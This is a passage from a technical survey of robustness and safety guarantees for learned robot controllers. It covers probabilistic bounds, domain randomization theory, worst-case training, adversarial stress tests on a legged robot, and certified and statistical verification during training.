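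The shape of the distribution is sometimes enough to bound the probability of success. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (Chen, Zhou and Aravena, 2006) describes a result by Barmish, Lagoa and Tempo for densities that are equally high in all directions from the nominal plant and never increase with distance from it. Any such density is a mixture of uniform distributions over smaller and larger regions around the nominal plant, so the probability of success is at least as high as in the worst of those regions. If the trolley's mass has such a density around 1 kg and stays within 0.2 kg of it, at most 5% of trolleys hit the barrier. The trolleys that weighed 1.1 to 1.2 kg did worse because their distribution is lopsided. Payloads and repairs often make a distribution lopsided, since they usually add weight.

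To use this result, the engineer needs the success rate for every size of region, because the rate can rise or fall as the region grows. Simulations can be reused across sizes, because a uniform draw from the largest region that falls inside a smaller one is also a uniform draw from the smaller one. With six parameters and sizes that differ by a factor of up to ten, covering every size takes on average less than 15 times as many simulations as covering one, however many sizes the engineer includes.

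### When samples prove the worst case

A finite number of tests can prove a worst-case claim if the engineer knows how fast the safety margin can change with the parameters. The margin is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if

$$|g(\xi) - g(\xi')| \ \le\ L\,\|\xi - \xi'\| \quad \text{for all } \xi, \xi' \in \Xi$$

Suppose every parameter vector in the box lies within a distance $\eta$ of a tested point, and every tested margin is greater than $L\eta$. Then for any $\xi$, with nearest tested point $\xi_i$,

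$$g(\xi) \ \ge\ g(\xi_i) - L\eta \ >\ 0$$

and the controller is safe everywhere in the box. For the trolley, one test is enough. Its margin is $0.59 - m/2$, so $L = 0.5$ per kilogram. A test at 0.98 kg gives a margin of 0.10 m. No mass between 0.8 and 1.16 kg is more than 0.18 kg away, so the margin can fall by at most 0.09 m, and the whole interval is safe.

With six parameters, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, let $L = 5$ and $\eta = 0.05$, and let distance be the largest difference in any single parameter. A grid with ten points per axis, spaced 0.1 apart and starting at 0.05, puts every combination of values within 0.05 of a tested one. This requires a million tests, and each must show a margin above 0.25. If $L$ refers to Euclidean distance instead, the corners of a grid cell are farther from its centre, so the same $\eta$ requires 25 points per axis, or 244 million tests.

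A million random draws can't replace the grid, because if the box is cut into a million equal cells, the draws leave about 37% of them empty. The grid has a point in every box-shaped pocket at least 0.1 wide on each axis, so testing the grid points would reveal the pocket from the start of this section without any knowledge of $L$. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is needed to rule out smaller pockets between the points.

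$L$ is hard to determine. The steepest slope between two tested points is only a lower estimate, because the margin may change faster between them. A valid upper bound has to come from the equations, which requires the same kind of analysis a verifier performs. If a difference between two trajectories can grow by 2% per step, it can grow by a factor of more than 500,000 over the 667 steps of a powertrain episode, so a bound built up step by step may be too loose to be useful. For robots with contacts, $L$ may not exist, because even a tiny difference in leg mass can determine whether a foot clears a step or catches it, which can lead to completely different trajectories.

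### Guarantees for randomized training

Tests and grids evaluate a given policy, but there is also theory on what randomized training itself guarantees. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compares the trained policy's return over an episode of $H$ steps with that of the best possible policy for the real system. In the worst case, the shortfall is proportional to $H$.

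Their model is a latent Markov decision process, in which each episode draws one simulator from a set and doesn't tell the policy which. The theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- The real system is one of the simulators in the set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- Training finds the policy with the highest average return among all policies with memory.
- In every simulator, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average.

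For $M$ simulators, the shortfall is then at most of the order of

$$D\,\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

This bound grows more slowly than $H$, so the loss per step tends to zero in long episodes. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, a policy can identify the real one quickly, and the bound grows only as a power of $\log H$. In general, no policy can guarantee a shortfall below the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$.

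One step of the proof shows what a high average implies for a single system. Suppose some policy falls short by at most $C$ in every simulator. The randomized policy has the highest average return, so its shortfalls over all $M$ simulators add up to at most $MC$. None of them is negative, so the shortfall on the real system can't exceed $MC$ either. With continuous parameters, the bound becomes

$$\text{shortfall} \ \le\ \frac{C}{\nu_d} + L\,d$$

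where $\nu_d$ is the probability of drawing a plant within distance $d$ of the real one, and $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for the policy's return in that neighbourhood. If the real robot sits in a pocket that training hits once in a million draws, the first term is a million times $C$. The theorem therefore allows for just the kind of failure that the pocket example describes.

The bounds are also numerically weak. With ten simulators, $D = 10$ and a constant factor of 1, the general bound is larger than $H$ until the episode reaches about 1.7 million steps, or more than nine hours at 50 steps a second. The fourth assumption excludes lasting damage, because a broken robot can't return to its earlier states. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the shortfall can be proportional to $H$. Even with it, the theorems are about return, so a policy can satisfy them and still fall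 over while identifying the plant it controls.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the distribution fitted in offline domain randomization shrinks to the true parameter vector. The simulator must be correct and the data informative. Each recorded transition must also have at least some fixed probability under every distribution the method might fit, which is impossible with a simulator without noise. The basic version of the theorem assumes that transitions are independent, but successive steps of one run are not, and the paper gives a weaker condition for that case. The theorem covers only the estimate, and a policy trained on a perfectly estimated plant can still be unsafe.

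### Linear plants

*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) states that, as far as its authors know, every bound on the sim-to-real gap under randomization requires a finite set of actions. There is an exception for linear plants with quadratic costs, where the actions are continuous. Fujinami and colleagues assume that the engineer runs $N$ experiments on the real plant and estimates its matrices by least squares. They then compare three ways to design a controller:

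- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact.
- Robust control considers an ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true parameters with a chosen confidence. It minimizes the largest excess cost over that set, where the excess cost is the amount by which a controller's cost exceeds the lowest possible.
- Domain randomization draws plants uniformly from the same ellipsoid and minimizes the average cost.

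The randomized and the worst-case design thus use the same set in different ways. With plenty of data, the main terms in the bounds on the excess cost are, up to constant factors,

$$\text{randomization: } \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H F^{-1})}{N}, \qquad \text{robust control: } \frac{d\,\|H F^{-1}\|}{N}$$

Here $F$ measures how much an experiment reveals about the parameters, $H$ measures how much errors in them worsen performance, and $d$ is the number of parameters. The trace adds up the effects of errors in all directions, while the norm takes only the largest. With 12 parameters, the bound for robust control is 12 times the bound for randomization if only one direction of error matters, and the two are equal if all directions matter equally. Certainty equivalence has the same main term as randomization, and no method can improve on it.

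These results favour randomization, but they compare only upper bounds. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that robust control really is slower, but they have not proved it. Their simulations of a three-state plant, repeated 500 times, are consistent with this.

Robust control has the stronger theory when there is little data. In one example, the plant is $x_{t+1} = 1.05\,x_t + u_t$ plus noise, and the coefficient is estimated as 1.01. Certainty equivalence chooses the gain −0.0424, which leaves the true plant unstable because $1.05 - 0.0424$ is greater than 1. Robust control over any set of coefficients between 0.3 and 1.8 that includes 1.05 gives a stable controller. Randomization over an interval around 1.05 would also work here, since any gain that failed to stabilize the plant on part of the interval would have an infinite average cost.

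In the simulations, too, randomization stabilized the plant with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues could not prove this advantage in general because they could not rule out a controller that performs very badly near the true plant and well elsewhere. Small regions of poor performance like this also limit what random testing can prove.

Other theorems address whether training finds the controller that performs best on average. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent finds it for a fixed sample of plants if the plants are similar enough. Fujinami and colleagues later proved convergence for controllers that use a finite number of past observations. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) studies training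 that draws new plants at every step, as robot training usually does. It proves that this method converges to the best controller for the true average. In the paper's experiments, the method also produced better and more consistent controllers than training on a fixed sample with the same amount of computation.

The plants in these proofs have to be extremely similar. The condition of Nguyen-Le and Matni limits the distance between any two plants to at most

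$$\frac{1}{50{,}000\,J^6}$$

where $J$ is the lowest achievable cost. Under their assumptions, $J$ is at least 2 for a plant with two states, so the limit is at most about 0.0000003. In the pendulum example with 25% variations, a single matrix entry ranges from 0.08 to 0.133, more than 100,000 times the limit. The algorithms work on much wider ranges in practice, but these theorems don't explain why. All the linear results also assume that the real plant is linear, and Fujinami and colleagues leave errors in the form of the model to future work, although they regard robustness to such errors as a key reason for randomization's success in robotics.

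### Can a worst-case design be riskier?

*Risk Analysis in Robust Control* argues that a worst-case design can be riskier than a probabilistic one. It compares how often each design fails, whereas the linear comparison measures data and cost. Chen, Aravena and Zhou point out that a worst-case design ignores parameter values outside its box, while a probabilistic design accepts a few failures inside the box and may do much better outside it. They also prove that for any linear controller of the usual form, some values outside the box make the closed loop unstable, so no finite box covers everything. This is also true of probabilistic designs, so the argument depends on how likely the failures are.

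Their main example is the plant

$$\dot y = p\,y + q\,u$$

where $p$ has mean −10 and standard deviation 10, and $q$ has mean 20 and standard deviation 5. Both are normally distributed and independent. The box extends 17 in each direction from the means and contains 91% of the probability. Controller A multiplies the error by 3 and passes the result through a lag of 0.1 seconds. It stabilizes every plant in the box. Controller B multiplies the error by 2, without a lag, and fails on 0.02% of the box. Yet over the whole distribution, A fails 112 times as often as B. In a second example, the ratio is about 22,000.

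The numbers are correct, and they arise because controller A is unstable whenever $p$ is above 10. That threshold lies outside the box but only two standard deviations from the mean. The lag causes this limit, and removing the lag leaves a plain gain of 3, which the paper doesn't consider.

| Controller | Stable if | Largest box it can handle | Probability of instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gain 3 with lag | $p < 10$ and $p < 3q$ | ±17.5 | 2.3% |
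| B: gain 2 | $p < 2q$ | ±16.7 | 0.02% |
| Gain 3 without lag | $p < 3q$ | ±17.5 | 0.005% |

The plain gain of 3 has the same worst-case guarantee as A and about a quarter of the risk of B. In the second example, removing the lag from the worst-case controller also keeps its guarantee and lowers its risk to that of the probabilistic controller. The examples show that two controllers with the same certificate can carry very different risks, but not that requiring a certificate leads to the riskier one.

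The box is also poorly shaped, because it allows the same deviation for both parameters although $p$ varies twice as much as $q$. A box that extends 2.79 standard deviations in every direction contains about 99% of the probability instead of 91%. The gain of 3 still stabilizes every plant in that box, while A and B each fail on at least one, so a worst-case test on it would have picked the controller with the lowest risk of the three.

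Chen, Aravena and Zhou are right that a certificate alone doesn't determine the risk outside the box. For the original box, the proof guarantees only that the probability of failure is at most 9%, the share of plants it doesn't cover. Random tests can help assess the remaining risk if the plants are drawn from the full distribution. Controller A would pass 459 such tests only about once in 40,000 attempts. If the engineer drew all 459 plants from inside the box, A would pass every time.

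## Experiments that look for failures inside the training range

Random tests can bound the size of the unsafe part of a range, but they may miss it entirely. Several studies have searched for it by testing chosen parameter values, covering the range with a grid, or training an adversary to make the controller fail. These studies also compare policies trained with randomization to policies trained on a single plant, which shows how much randomization helps.

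### A light and a heavy pendulum

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained policies that choose a control command and how long to hold it. A safety filter checks every decision by predicting the next angle with a linear model that assumes the nominal mass. If the predicted angle passes a threshold, the filter substitutes the command of a conventional backup controller and sets the holding time to its minimum.

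One set of policies was trained at the nominal mass. The other was trained with a mass drawn uniformly from 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal at the start of each episode. The table gives the share of steps on which the filter overrode the policy, averaged over 100 test episodes.

| Plant | Test mass | Trained at nominal mass | Trained with random masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.7 × nominal | 30.48% | 0% |
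| Pendulum | Nominal | 0% | 0.04% |
| Pendulum | 1.3 × nominal | 4.99% | 6.42% |
| Cart and pole | 0.7 × nominal | 13.91% | 0.16% |
| Cart and pole | 1.3 × nominal | 0.81% | 0.29% |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.7 × nominal | 0.15% | 1.23% |

With the light pendulum, randomization removed the need for the filter, and with the light cart and pole it nearly did. With the planar quadrotor, overrides were already rare without randomization and became slightly more frequent with it. In a larger quadrotor model with 12 states, neither policy ever triggered the filter at any of the three masses, but randomization reduced the average holding time, which the policy was meant to maximize, from 0.302 to 0.276 seconds.

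The heavy pendulum is less reassuring. A mass of 1.3 times nominal is well inside the training range, yet randomization raised the override rate a little. It also made the episodes much less alike, with a standard deviation of 13.03 percentage points instead of 1.68. Override rates can't be negative, so the mean of their squares is at most the largest rate times the mean rate. This gives a lower bound on the worst episode:

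$$\text{largest rate} \ \ge\ \frac{6.42^2 + 13.03^2}{6.42} \ \approx\ 33\%$$

For the policy trained at nominal mass, the same statistics limit the worst of the 100 episodes to about 22%. Randomization therefore made the worst episode at this mass worse, although the averages differ by less than two points.

An override does not mean the system fell, and Haroon and colleagues report that it stayed stable at every mass tested. The table covers one training run per policy, so another run might not show the same weakness. The tests included neither the ends of the training range, 0.6 and 1.4, nor a search for the worst mass.

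### Average and worst-case returns

A search for the worst value needs to know which direction reduces the safety margin. For the trolley from the first section, the margin falls by 0.5 m for every extra kilogram. An optimizer that starts at 1.0 kg and follows this slope reaches 1.2 kg and finds the collision, which a random draw finds 5% of the time. A robot simulator with contacts rarely provides a slope that is this easy to use, but a neural network can learn an approximate one.

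Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, built a search of this kind into training. Their method, M2TD3, replaces the average in domain randomization with a minimum:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi \in \Xi}\ J(\pi, \xi)$$

A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return from the state, the action and the parameter vector. Because the parameters are an input to the critic, the algorithm can calculate which small change in them would lower the predicted return most. It keeps five candidates for the worst parameter vector. At each update, it picks the worst candidate, adjusts the policy to do better with those parameters, and moves the candidate to where the policy does worse. It replaces a candidate with a random one if the candidate gets too close to another or is rarely the worst.

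Tanabe and colleagues compared this with domain randomization on 19 tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each task has one to three uncertain parameters, which stay constant during an episode. Both methods used the TD3 learning algorithm. After training, the team ran each policy 30 times at every point of a grid with ten values per parameter, or up to 1,000 points. They estimated the worst case as the lowest average return on the grid. The table shows seven of the tasks, with results averaged over ten training runs.

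| Task and parameter range | Randomization: average | Randomization: worst | M2TD3: average | M2TD3: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, pole mass 1 to 31 | 932 | 318 | 966 | 822 |
| Same, with cart mass 1 to 11 | 918 | 57 | 613 | 356 |
| Four-legged "ant", torso mass 0.1 to 3, one leg's mass 0.01 to 3 | 6,320 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 4,130 |
| Two-legged "cheetah", friction 0.1 to 4 | 5,930 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 3,140 |
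| Same, friction 0.1 to 3 | 8,110 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 5,270 |
| One-legged hopper, friction 0.1 to 3 | 2,570 | 528 | 2,680 | 621 |
| Same, friction 0.1 to 2 | 3,440 | 3,420 | 2,960 | 2,880 |

The two pole tasks show most clearly that a controller can have a good average over a range and still do badly at some points in it. The score is the number of steps the pole stays up, to a maximum of 1,000. In the second task, training with randomization gives an average score of 918, but at the worst combination of masses the pole falls after about 57 steps. With an average that high, at most about eight of the 100 points on the grid can be this bad.

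When only one mass is uncertain, the randomized policy does badly on light poles. The sampling distribution may have contributed. The default mass is 4.9, but masses are drawn uniformly from 1 to 31, so a pole is lighter than 4 only 10% of the time.

M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return in 13 of the 19 tasks, and randomization had the higher average return in 13. The other method was ahead in the remaining six in each case. Many of the worst-case differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. The difference exceeds twice its standard error in eight tasks. M2TD3 did better in seven of these, and randomization did better in the cheetah task with the narrower friction range.

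Despite the remaining failures, randomization usually improved the worst case. In at least 16 of the 19 tasks, the policy trained with randomization had a higher worst-case return than the one trained only at the default parameter values. On the first pole task, the worst-case return was 318 with randomization and 24 without it.

Randomization works best when the return varies little across the range. On the hopper with friction from 0.1 to 2, its worst return is within 1% of its average, so raising the average also raises the worst case. Extending the range to 3 cuts the worst return to less than a sixth of its previous value, while the average falls by only a quarter. An engineer who watched only the average during training would probably underestimate how much the wider range had reduced the worst return.

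In theory, a method that maximizes worst-case performance should never do worse than randomization on that measure. Tanabe and colleagues attribute its losses to the difficulty of the optimization, and two of their other results support this. A softer version, which trains on all five candidates and gives more weight to those that are often the worst, beat randomization at the worst case in 15 tasks, compared with 13 for the original version. When they based the original version on DDPG, an older algorithm than TD3, it beat the randomized TD3 policy in only seven. The choice of learning algorithm can therefore matter as much as whether training maximizes the average or the minimum.

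The worst parameter value isn't always at the edge of the range. While M2TD3 trained on the cheetah with friction from 0.1 to 4, the worst grid value kept moving between 0.1, about 0.5 and 4. Testing only the corners, as in the powertrain study, would miss a weakness at 0.5.

Neighbouring pole masses on the grid are 3.3 apart, so the true worst case may lie between them and be lower than the table shows. Noise can instead make the table's worst case too low, because the lowest of many averages over 30 episodes is likely to be one with unlucky starts.

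### Limits on unsafe steps

A low return can mean that a robot walked slowly or that it fell. In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) measured safety separately from return on five simulated tasks involving a cart and pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. They allowed a policy an average of at most 100 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They trained each method five times per task and tested the policies on plants with altered parameters.

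| Training method | Share of tests within the limit | Reward relative to no randomization | Cost relative to no randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plant, no randomization | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Randomizing the parameter that the tests vary | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Randomizing a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary that interferes with 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Risk-averse training | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |

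Randomizing the right parameter gave the highest reward and greatly improved safety, but the policies still broke the limit in 24% of tests. Some of those tests may lie outside the training range, because the randomized policies trained on only a subset of the test plants. Randomizing the wrong parameter helped very little. The choice of parameters in a randomization table therefore matters, since good performance over a range of masses is little evidence of good performance when friction changes.

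The risk-averse method in the last row optimizes for something between the average and the worst case. It trains on one plant and creates five variants of each recorded transition by changing the movement in each coordinate by up to 20%. It then ranks the variants from worst to best and gives them weights of about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. The method met the limit in 80% of tests with these weights and in 74% with equal weights. The extra weight on bad outcomes probably explains the difference, although six points is not much with five training runs per task.

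All these percentages use a lenient definition of safety, under which a policy that is unsafe for 90 steps in every episode still counts as safe. The worst-case claim in the first section allows no unsafe steps.

### Constant parameters and changing ones

The light pole has a fixed mass inside the training range, so the randomized policy's failure to balance it disproves the claim that the policy can balance every pole in that range. A failure under a sequence of changing values doesn't disprove that claim because, as with the playground swing, each value might be harmless if it stayed constant.

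The distinction appears in the equations for the critic. M2TD3 predicts the return $Q$ for a parameter vector that stays the same:

$$Q(s, a, \xi) = r_\xi(s, a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s', \pi(s'), \xi)\,\big]$$

Here $r_\xi$ is the reward for the current step, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. M3DDPG, an earlier method that Tanabe and colleagues also tested, assumes that the worst parameter vector can be chosen afresh at every step:

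$$Q(s, a, \xi) = r_\xi(s, a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\min_{\xi' \in \Xi} Q(s', \pi(s'), \xi')\,\Big]$$

The second equation prepares the policy for a stronger opponent, which made it too cautious when the parameters were constant. When both methods used DDPG, the version for constant parameters had the higher worst-case return in 17 of the 19 tasks. An engineer therefore has to decide which kind of uncertainty the machine will face before choosing the training method. When a search finds a failure, the engineer should also report which kind of uncertainty the search used.

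### An adversary for a walking robot

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known search on a legged robot, used changing disturbances to attack controllers of ANYmal, a four-legged robot of roughly 50 kg. The adversary is another neural network, trained by reinforcement learning. It loses a point for every step that the robot survives and earns smaller rewards for tilting the body, shaking it and overloading the motors. An extra training term keeps the attack smooth, because without it the adversary jumps between the largest allowed values, which real disturbances rarely do.

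The first target was a simple walking policy that had trained without random pushes. In simulation, the robot walked on flat ground at 0.4 m/s while the adversary pushed its body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis, about a fifth of its weight. For comparison, Shi and colleagues tried four kinds of random test within the same force limit:

- a constant push
- random pushes that changed every two seconds
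- pushes of maximum strength in random directions, again changing every two seconds
- a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of the random tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, but the learned adversary toppled the robot every time. According to the formula for fresh tests, 1,000 independent trials without a fall show with 99% confidence that the probability of a fall is below 0.46%. That bound may well be correct for random pushes, but it doesn't cover the adversary's pushes, which depend on what the robot is doing at each moment.

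Shi and colleagues then tested whether randomization is enough. They trained a similar policy with random pushes of up to 100 N that changed five times a second, and trained a new adversary with the same force limit. The adversary still made the robot fall, but it needed larger forces than it did against a policy trained without pushes. Further training against the adversary's attacks raised the necessary force again.

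A rough calculation suggests why random pushes in training left this weakness. Seven pushes at five a second last 1.4 seconds, and each has a forward and a sideways component, which makes 14 numbers. If a fall requires each number to lie in a particular quarter of its range, random draws produce such a sequence about once in $4^{14}$ (roughly 270 million) attempts, whereas an adversary that reacts to the robot can select the pushes instead of relying on chance.

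The experiment disproves a claim about pushes that may change during the episode. It doesn't identify a constant push, mass or friction inside the training range that topples the robot, so the claim about constant parameters remains open. Among the random tests, only the one with a constant push bears on that claim. It produced no failure, but random trials are a weak way to search for one.

The second target was much harder. Miki and colleagues had developed it for rough ground, and the winning team used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition held underground. The adversary could alter the quantities in this table:

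| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | ±0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Error in the estimated roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° |
| Force on the feet | ±15 N |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its limit per step of 0.02 seconds, so a swing from one extreme to the other took at least 0.4 seconds. Within these limits, attacks that altered only the commands, only the orientation estimate or only the forces never made the robot fall, but attacks that altered any two of them did.

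Shi and colleagues repeated the attack on the real robot, using only false commands and orientation errors because they couldn't reproduce the forces accurately. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance in both simulation and reality, and the experimenters stopped the real one just before it hit the ground. With errors of up to 2°, the robot stayed upright in both. This agreement is good evidence that the weakness is not an artefact of the simulator.

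The experiments don't show how often such a fall would happen in normal use. Motion-capture measurements showed that the robot's orientation estimate can be off by almost 3° even on flat indoor ground, so the size of the adversary's errors is realistic. But the adversary also controlled their timing and combined them with unhelpful commands. Shi and colleagues call the risk non-negligible but say this controller rarely fails in the field.

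The team then fine-tuned the controller in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the adversary in 5% of cases, and the known attacks stopped working. New adversaries could not topple the robot, in simulation or in hardware tests, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. On four kinds of terrain, fine-tuning changed the average error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 m/s.

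Conventional controllers can have this weakness too. With the same limits on commands and orientation errors, an adversary toppled a simulated four-legged robot that used model predictive control, a conventional method that plans ahead with a model of the robot. The search would therefore still have been needed if a conventional controller had replaced the learned policy.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

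The new adversaries failed to topple the fine-tuned controller, but this was only one kind of search and doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. Another search in the same study missed a failure that did exist. When Shi and colleagues rewarded an adversary simply for lowering the robot's reward, it never caused a fall, although their usual adversary toppled the same controller. The robot's reward included penalties for poor walking that stopped once the robot fell, so the adversary did better by making it walk badly than by knocking it over.

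Most people missed the weakness too. Shi and colleagues asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simple policy in simulation, using a joystick to push the robot and change its commands. Each had five minutes, and only three succeeded, with the robot surviving between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary that could change its attack only five times a second toppled it in 1.38 seconds.

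Searches for constant parameters can fail in the same way. On the first pole task, M2TD3 reached a worst-case return of 577 with one candidate for the worst mass, 822 with five and 907 with ten. A single candidate can get stuck at a mass that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall, so the policy trains against the wrong mass. If the safety margin is flat except in a small region, an optimizer has no slope to follow and may do no better than random sampling.

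Fixing one failure can also leave the same failure in the opposite direction. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a policy with pushes mostly from the front and back. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to one side. After fine-tuning, the policy resisted those pushes but still fell when a second adversary pushed it to the other side. It improved in both directions only after another round of fine-tuning. Retesting only the first attack would have missed the second failure.

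A search that finds no failures doesn't provide a confidence level either, because its attempts aren't independent draws. An optimizer chooses each attempt based on earlier ones, so a million attempts may all have explored the same corner of the range. Shi and colleagues accordingly list as a limitation that their method isn't guaranteed to cover all weaknesses.

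## Training and verifying over the same range

The searches in the previous section found failures, and further training made policies more resistant to them, but this work produced neither a proof nor a confidence level. Other methods run a verifier or a statistical test during training and use the result to adjust the policy and often the range. Depending on the check, these methods produce a proof, a statistical certificate or only an estimate.

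### Adding the verifier's bounds to the loss

A policy can be safe and still be hard to verify. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained two policies for a unicycle model, a simplified car, one with a strong penalty on large reachable sets and the other with almost none. The car drove almost identically under both policies, but the same fast verifier computed much tighter reachable sets for the one trained with the strong penalty.

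This approach is known as certified training. In its simplest form, the loop has four steps:

1. Start from a box of starting states and compute an over-approximation of the reachable set at every time step, using the current policy.
2. Turn these sets into a loss, a number that is high when the sets are large or touch an obstacle.
3. Change the policy's weights in the direction that lowers the loss.
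4. Repeat until the sets pass the safety check or the training budget runs out.

The third step is possible because CROWN computes its bounds with differentiable operations, so the training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects the size and position of the sets.

Chaudhury and colleagues replace the reward with a loss that adds up the distance from the centre of each computed set to the goal, the overlap with obstacles and the volume of the sets. In one test, each coordinate of the starting state could be off by 0.1. A linear policy steered every simulated trajectory past the obstacles, but its computed sets touched one of them, so this did not prove that the policy avoids them. A small neural network reached the goal in 24 steps, and its sets stayed clear of the obstacles.

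Another term in the loss, which penalizes changes in the set from one step to the next, can extend the proof to all future time. In one run, the set at step 23 fit inside the set at step 22, so a car that enters the earlier set can never leave it. But that set is about 5.5 units long and the goal region is only 1 unit wide, so the proof shows only that the car stays near the goal, not that it stays inside.

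The proof comes from the final check of the finished policy. A low loss is not enough, because a small overlap with an obstacle may remain when training stops. Chaudhury and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training separate policies for different subsets of starting states when it happens.

Shen and Chou add the size of the reachable set to an ordinary training loss. For a controller, the ordinary part $L_{\text{track}}$ measures how closely it reproduces recorded commands and movements:

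$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{track}} + \lambda\,\log\Big(1 + \sum_{t}\sum_{j} \ell_{t,j}\Big)$$

Here $\ell_{t,j}$ is the width of the computed set at step $t$ in coordinate $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With an untrained policy, the sets can become very large over a long horizon, which makes training unstable. Shen and Chou therefore start with a horizon of one step and lengthen it gradually. They also start with a larger box of starting states than the target and shrink it. Automatic domain randomization instead starts with a narrow range and widens it.

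The penalty made the sets much tighter and the tracking only slightly worse, but long horizons remain difficult. For a quadrotor controller, the computed sets had a median volume 1.9 times that of sampled ones over the standard horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. Those ratios exclude the 42% of runs in which the computed volume became infinite. Splitting the starting box into eight pieces reduced the longer-horizon ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite results to 24%.

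### Splitting the hard regions during training

A fixed horizon is unnecessary if training also produces a Lyapunov function, the energy-like function $V$ that can cover all future time. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train $V$ and the controller together. From every state with $V(x) < \rho$, the value of $V$ has to fall by at least a fixed percentage in one step, and the next state has to stay inside the region under study. A function $g(x)$ measures how badly a state violates this condition, and a verifier computes an upper bound $\bar g(B)$ on the violation anywhere in a box $B$. If the region is cut into boxes $B_1, \dots, B_n$, the main part of the loss is

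$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\ \bar g(B_i) + c\big)$$

where $c$ is a small safety margin. A box is verified when $\bar g(B_i) \le 0$.

After each pass through the boxes, the algorithm halves every box it could not verify, choosing the direction that lowers the loss most. This concentrates computation where the bounds are loose. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million, and the algorithm verified 95.6% of them during training. The verifier α,β-CROWN then split the remaining boxes further and completed the proof.

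The loss also needs a term that rewards a large certified region. Without it, training could satisfy the condition by making $V$ so large everywhere that almost no state has $V(x) < \rho$.

Earlier methods trained on individual counterexamples, which removes violations at particular states but does not tighten the bounds over whole boxes. On the planar quadrotor, Shi and colleagues reduced the verification time from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and certified a region 16 times as large. In a harder version, where the controller has to estimate the state from limited measurements, the time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours and the region was 164 times as large. Because that region has eight dimensions, this is equivalent to making it about 1.9 times as wide in each.

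The 0.8-hour run time depended on passing the boxes from training to the verifier. When the verifier started from a single box instead, it had not finished after 12 hours.

### Which uncertainties certified training covers

All three studies certify ranges of starting states. The harder quadrotor problem also includes errors in the state estimate. None puts an interval on a mass or friction coefficient, so they don't certify the kind of range that domain randomization uses. The pendulum certificate with a 25% torque error, described earlier, is closer to that kind of range.

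The same methods would also work for plant parameters. Shen and Chou could add an uncertain mass as an extra state, as they already do for each motor command between updates. In the Lyapunov method, the mass would become another dimension of the boxes. If $V$ depends only on the original state, the proof would also cover a mass that changes at every step. Letting $V$ depend on the mass too makes the condition easier to satisfy, but the proof then covers only constant masses.

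The difficulty is the amount of computation required. The planar quadrotor has six state dimensions and already needed 29 million boxes during training. Adding the six uncertain constants of the powertrain study would double the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their work is limited to low-dimensional systems even without uncertain constants.

The proofs also depend on the model of the plant. Shi and colleagues assume known equations. Shen and Chou prove some of their results for a neural network trained to predict the plant's behavior, and they suggest adding calibrated bounds on the network's prediction error. If those bounds come from a statistical method, the combined guarantee is also statistical.

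### Enlarging a region after each passed test

Statistical testing avoids the problem of loose bounds, because it only needs simulated runs. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, built it into a method called Curr-ES, which trains a policy and enlarges the region in which it operates:

1. Design a linear controller for a simplified model and compute an ellipsoid of starting states that is provably safe in that model.
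2. Train a neural network on a set of sample runs that start in the ellipsoid. The algorithm tries random changes to the weights, scores them on whole runs and moves towards the better ones.
3. Test the network on fresh random runs. If any run breaks a safety limit or earns too low a reward, add it to the training set, retrain and start the test again from zero.
4. After a passed test, stretch the ellipsoid along one axis and return to training.
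5. If no policy passes in the stretched region, go back to the last one that did and stop stretching along that axis. Finish when no axis is left.

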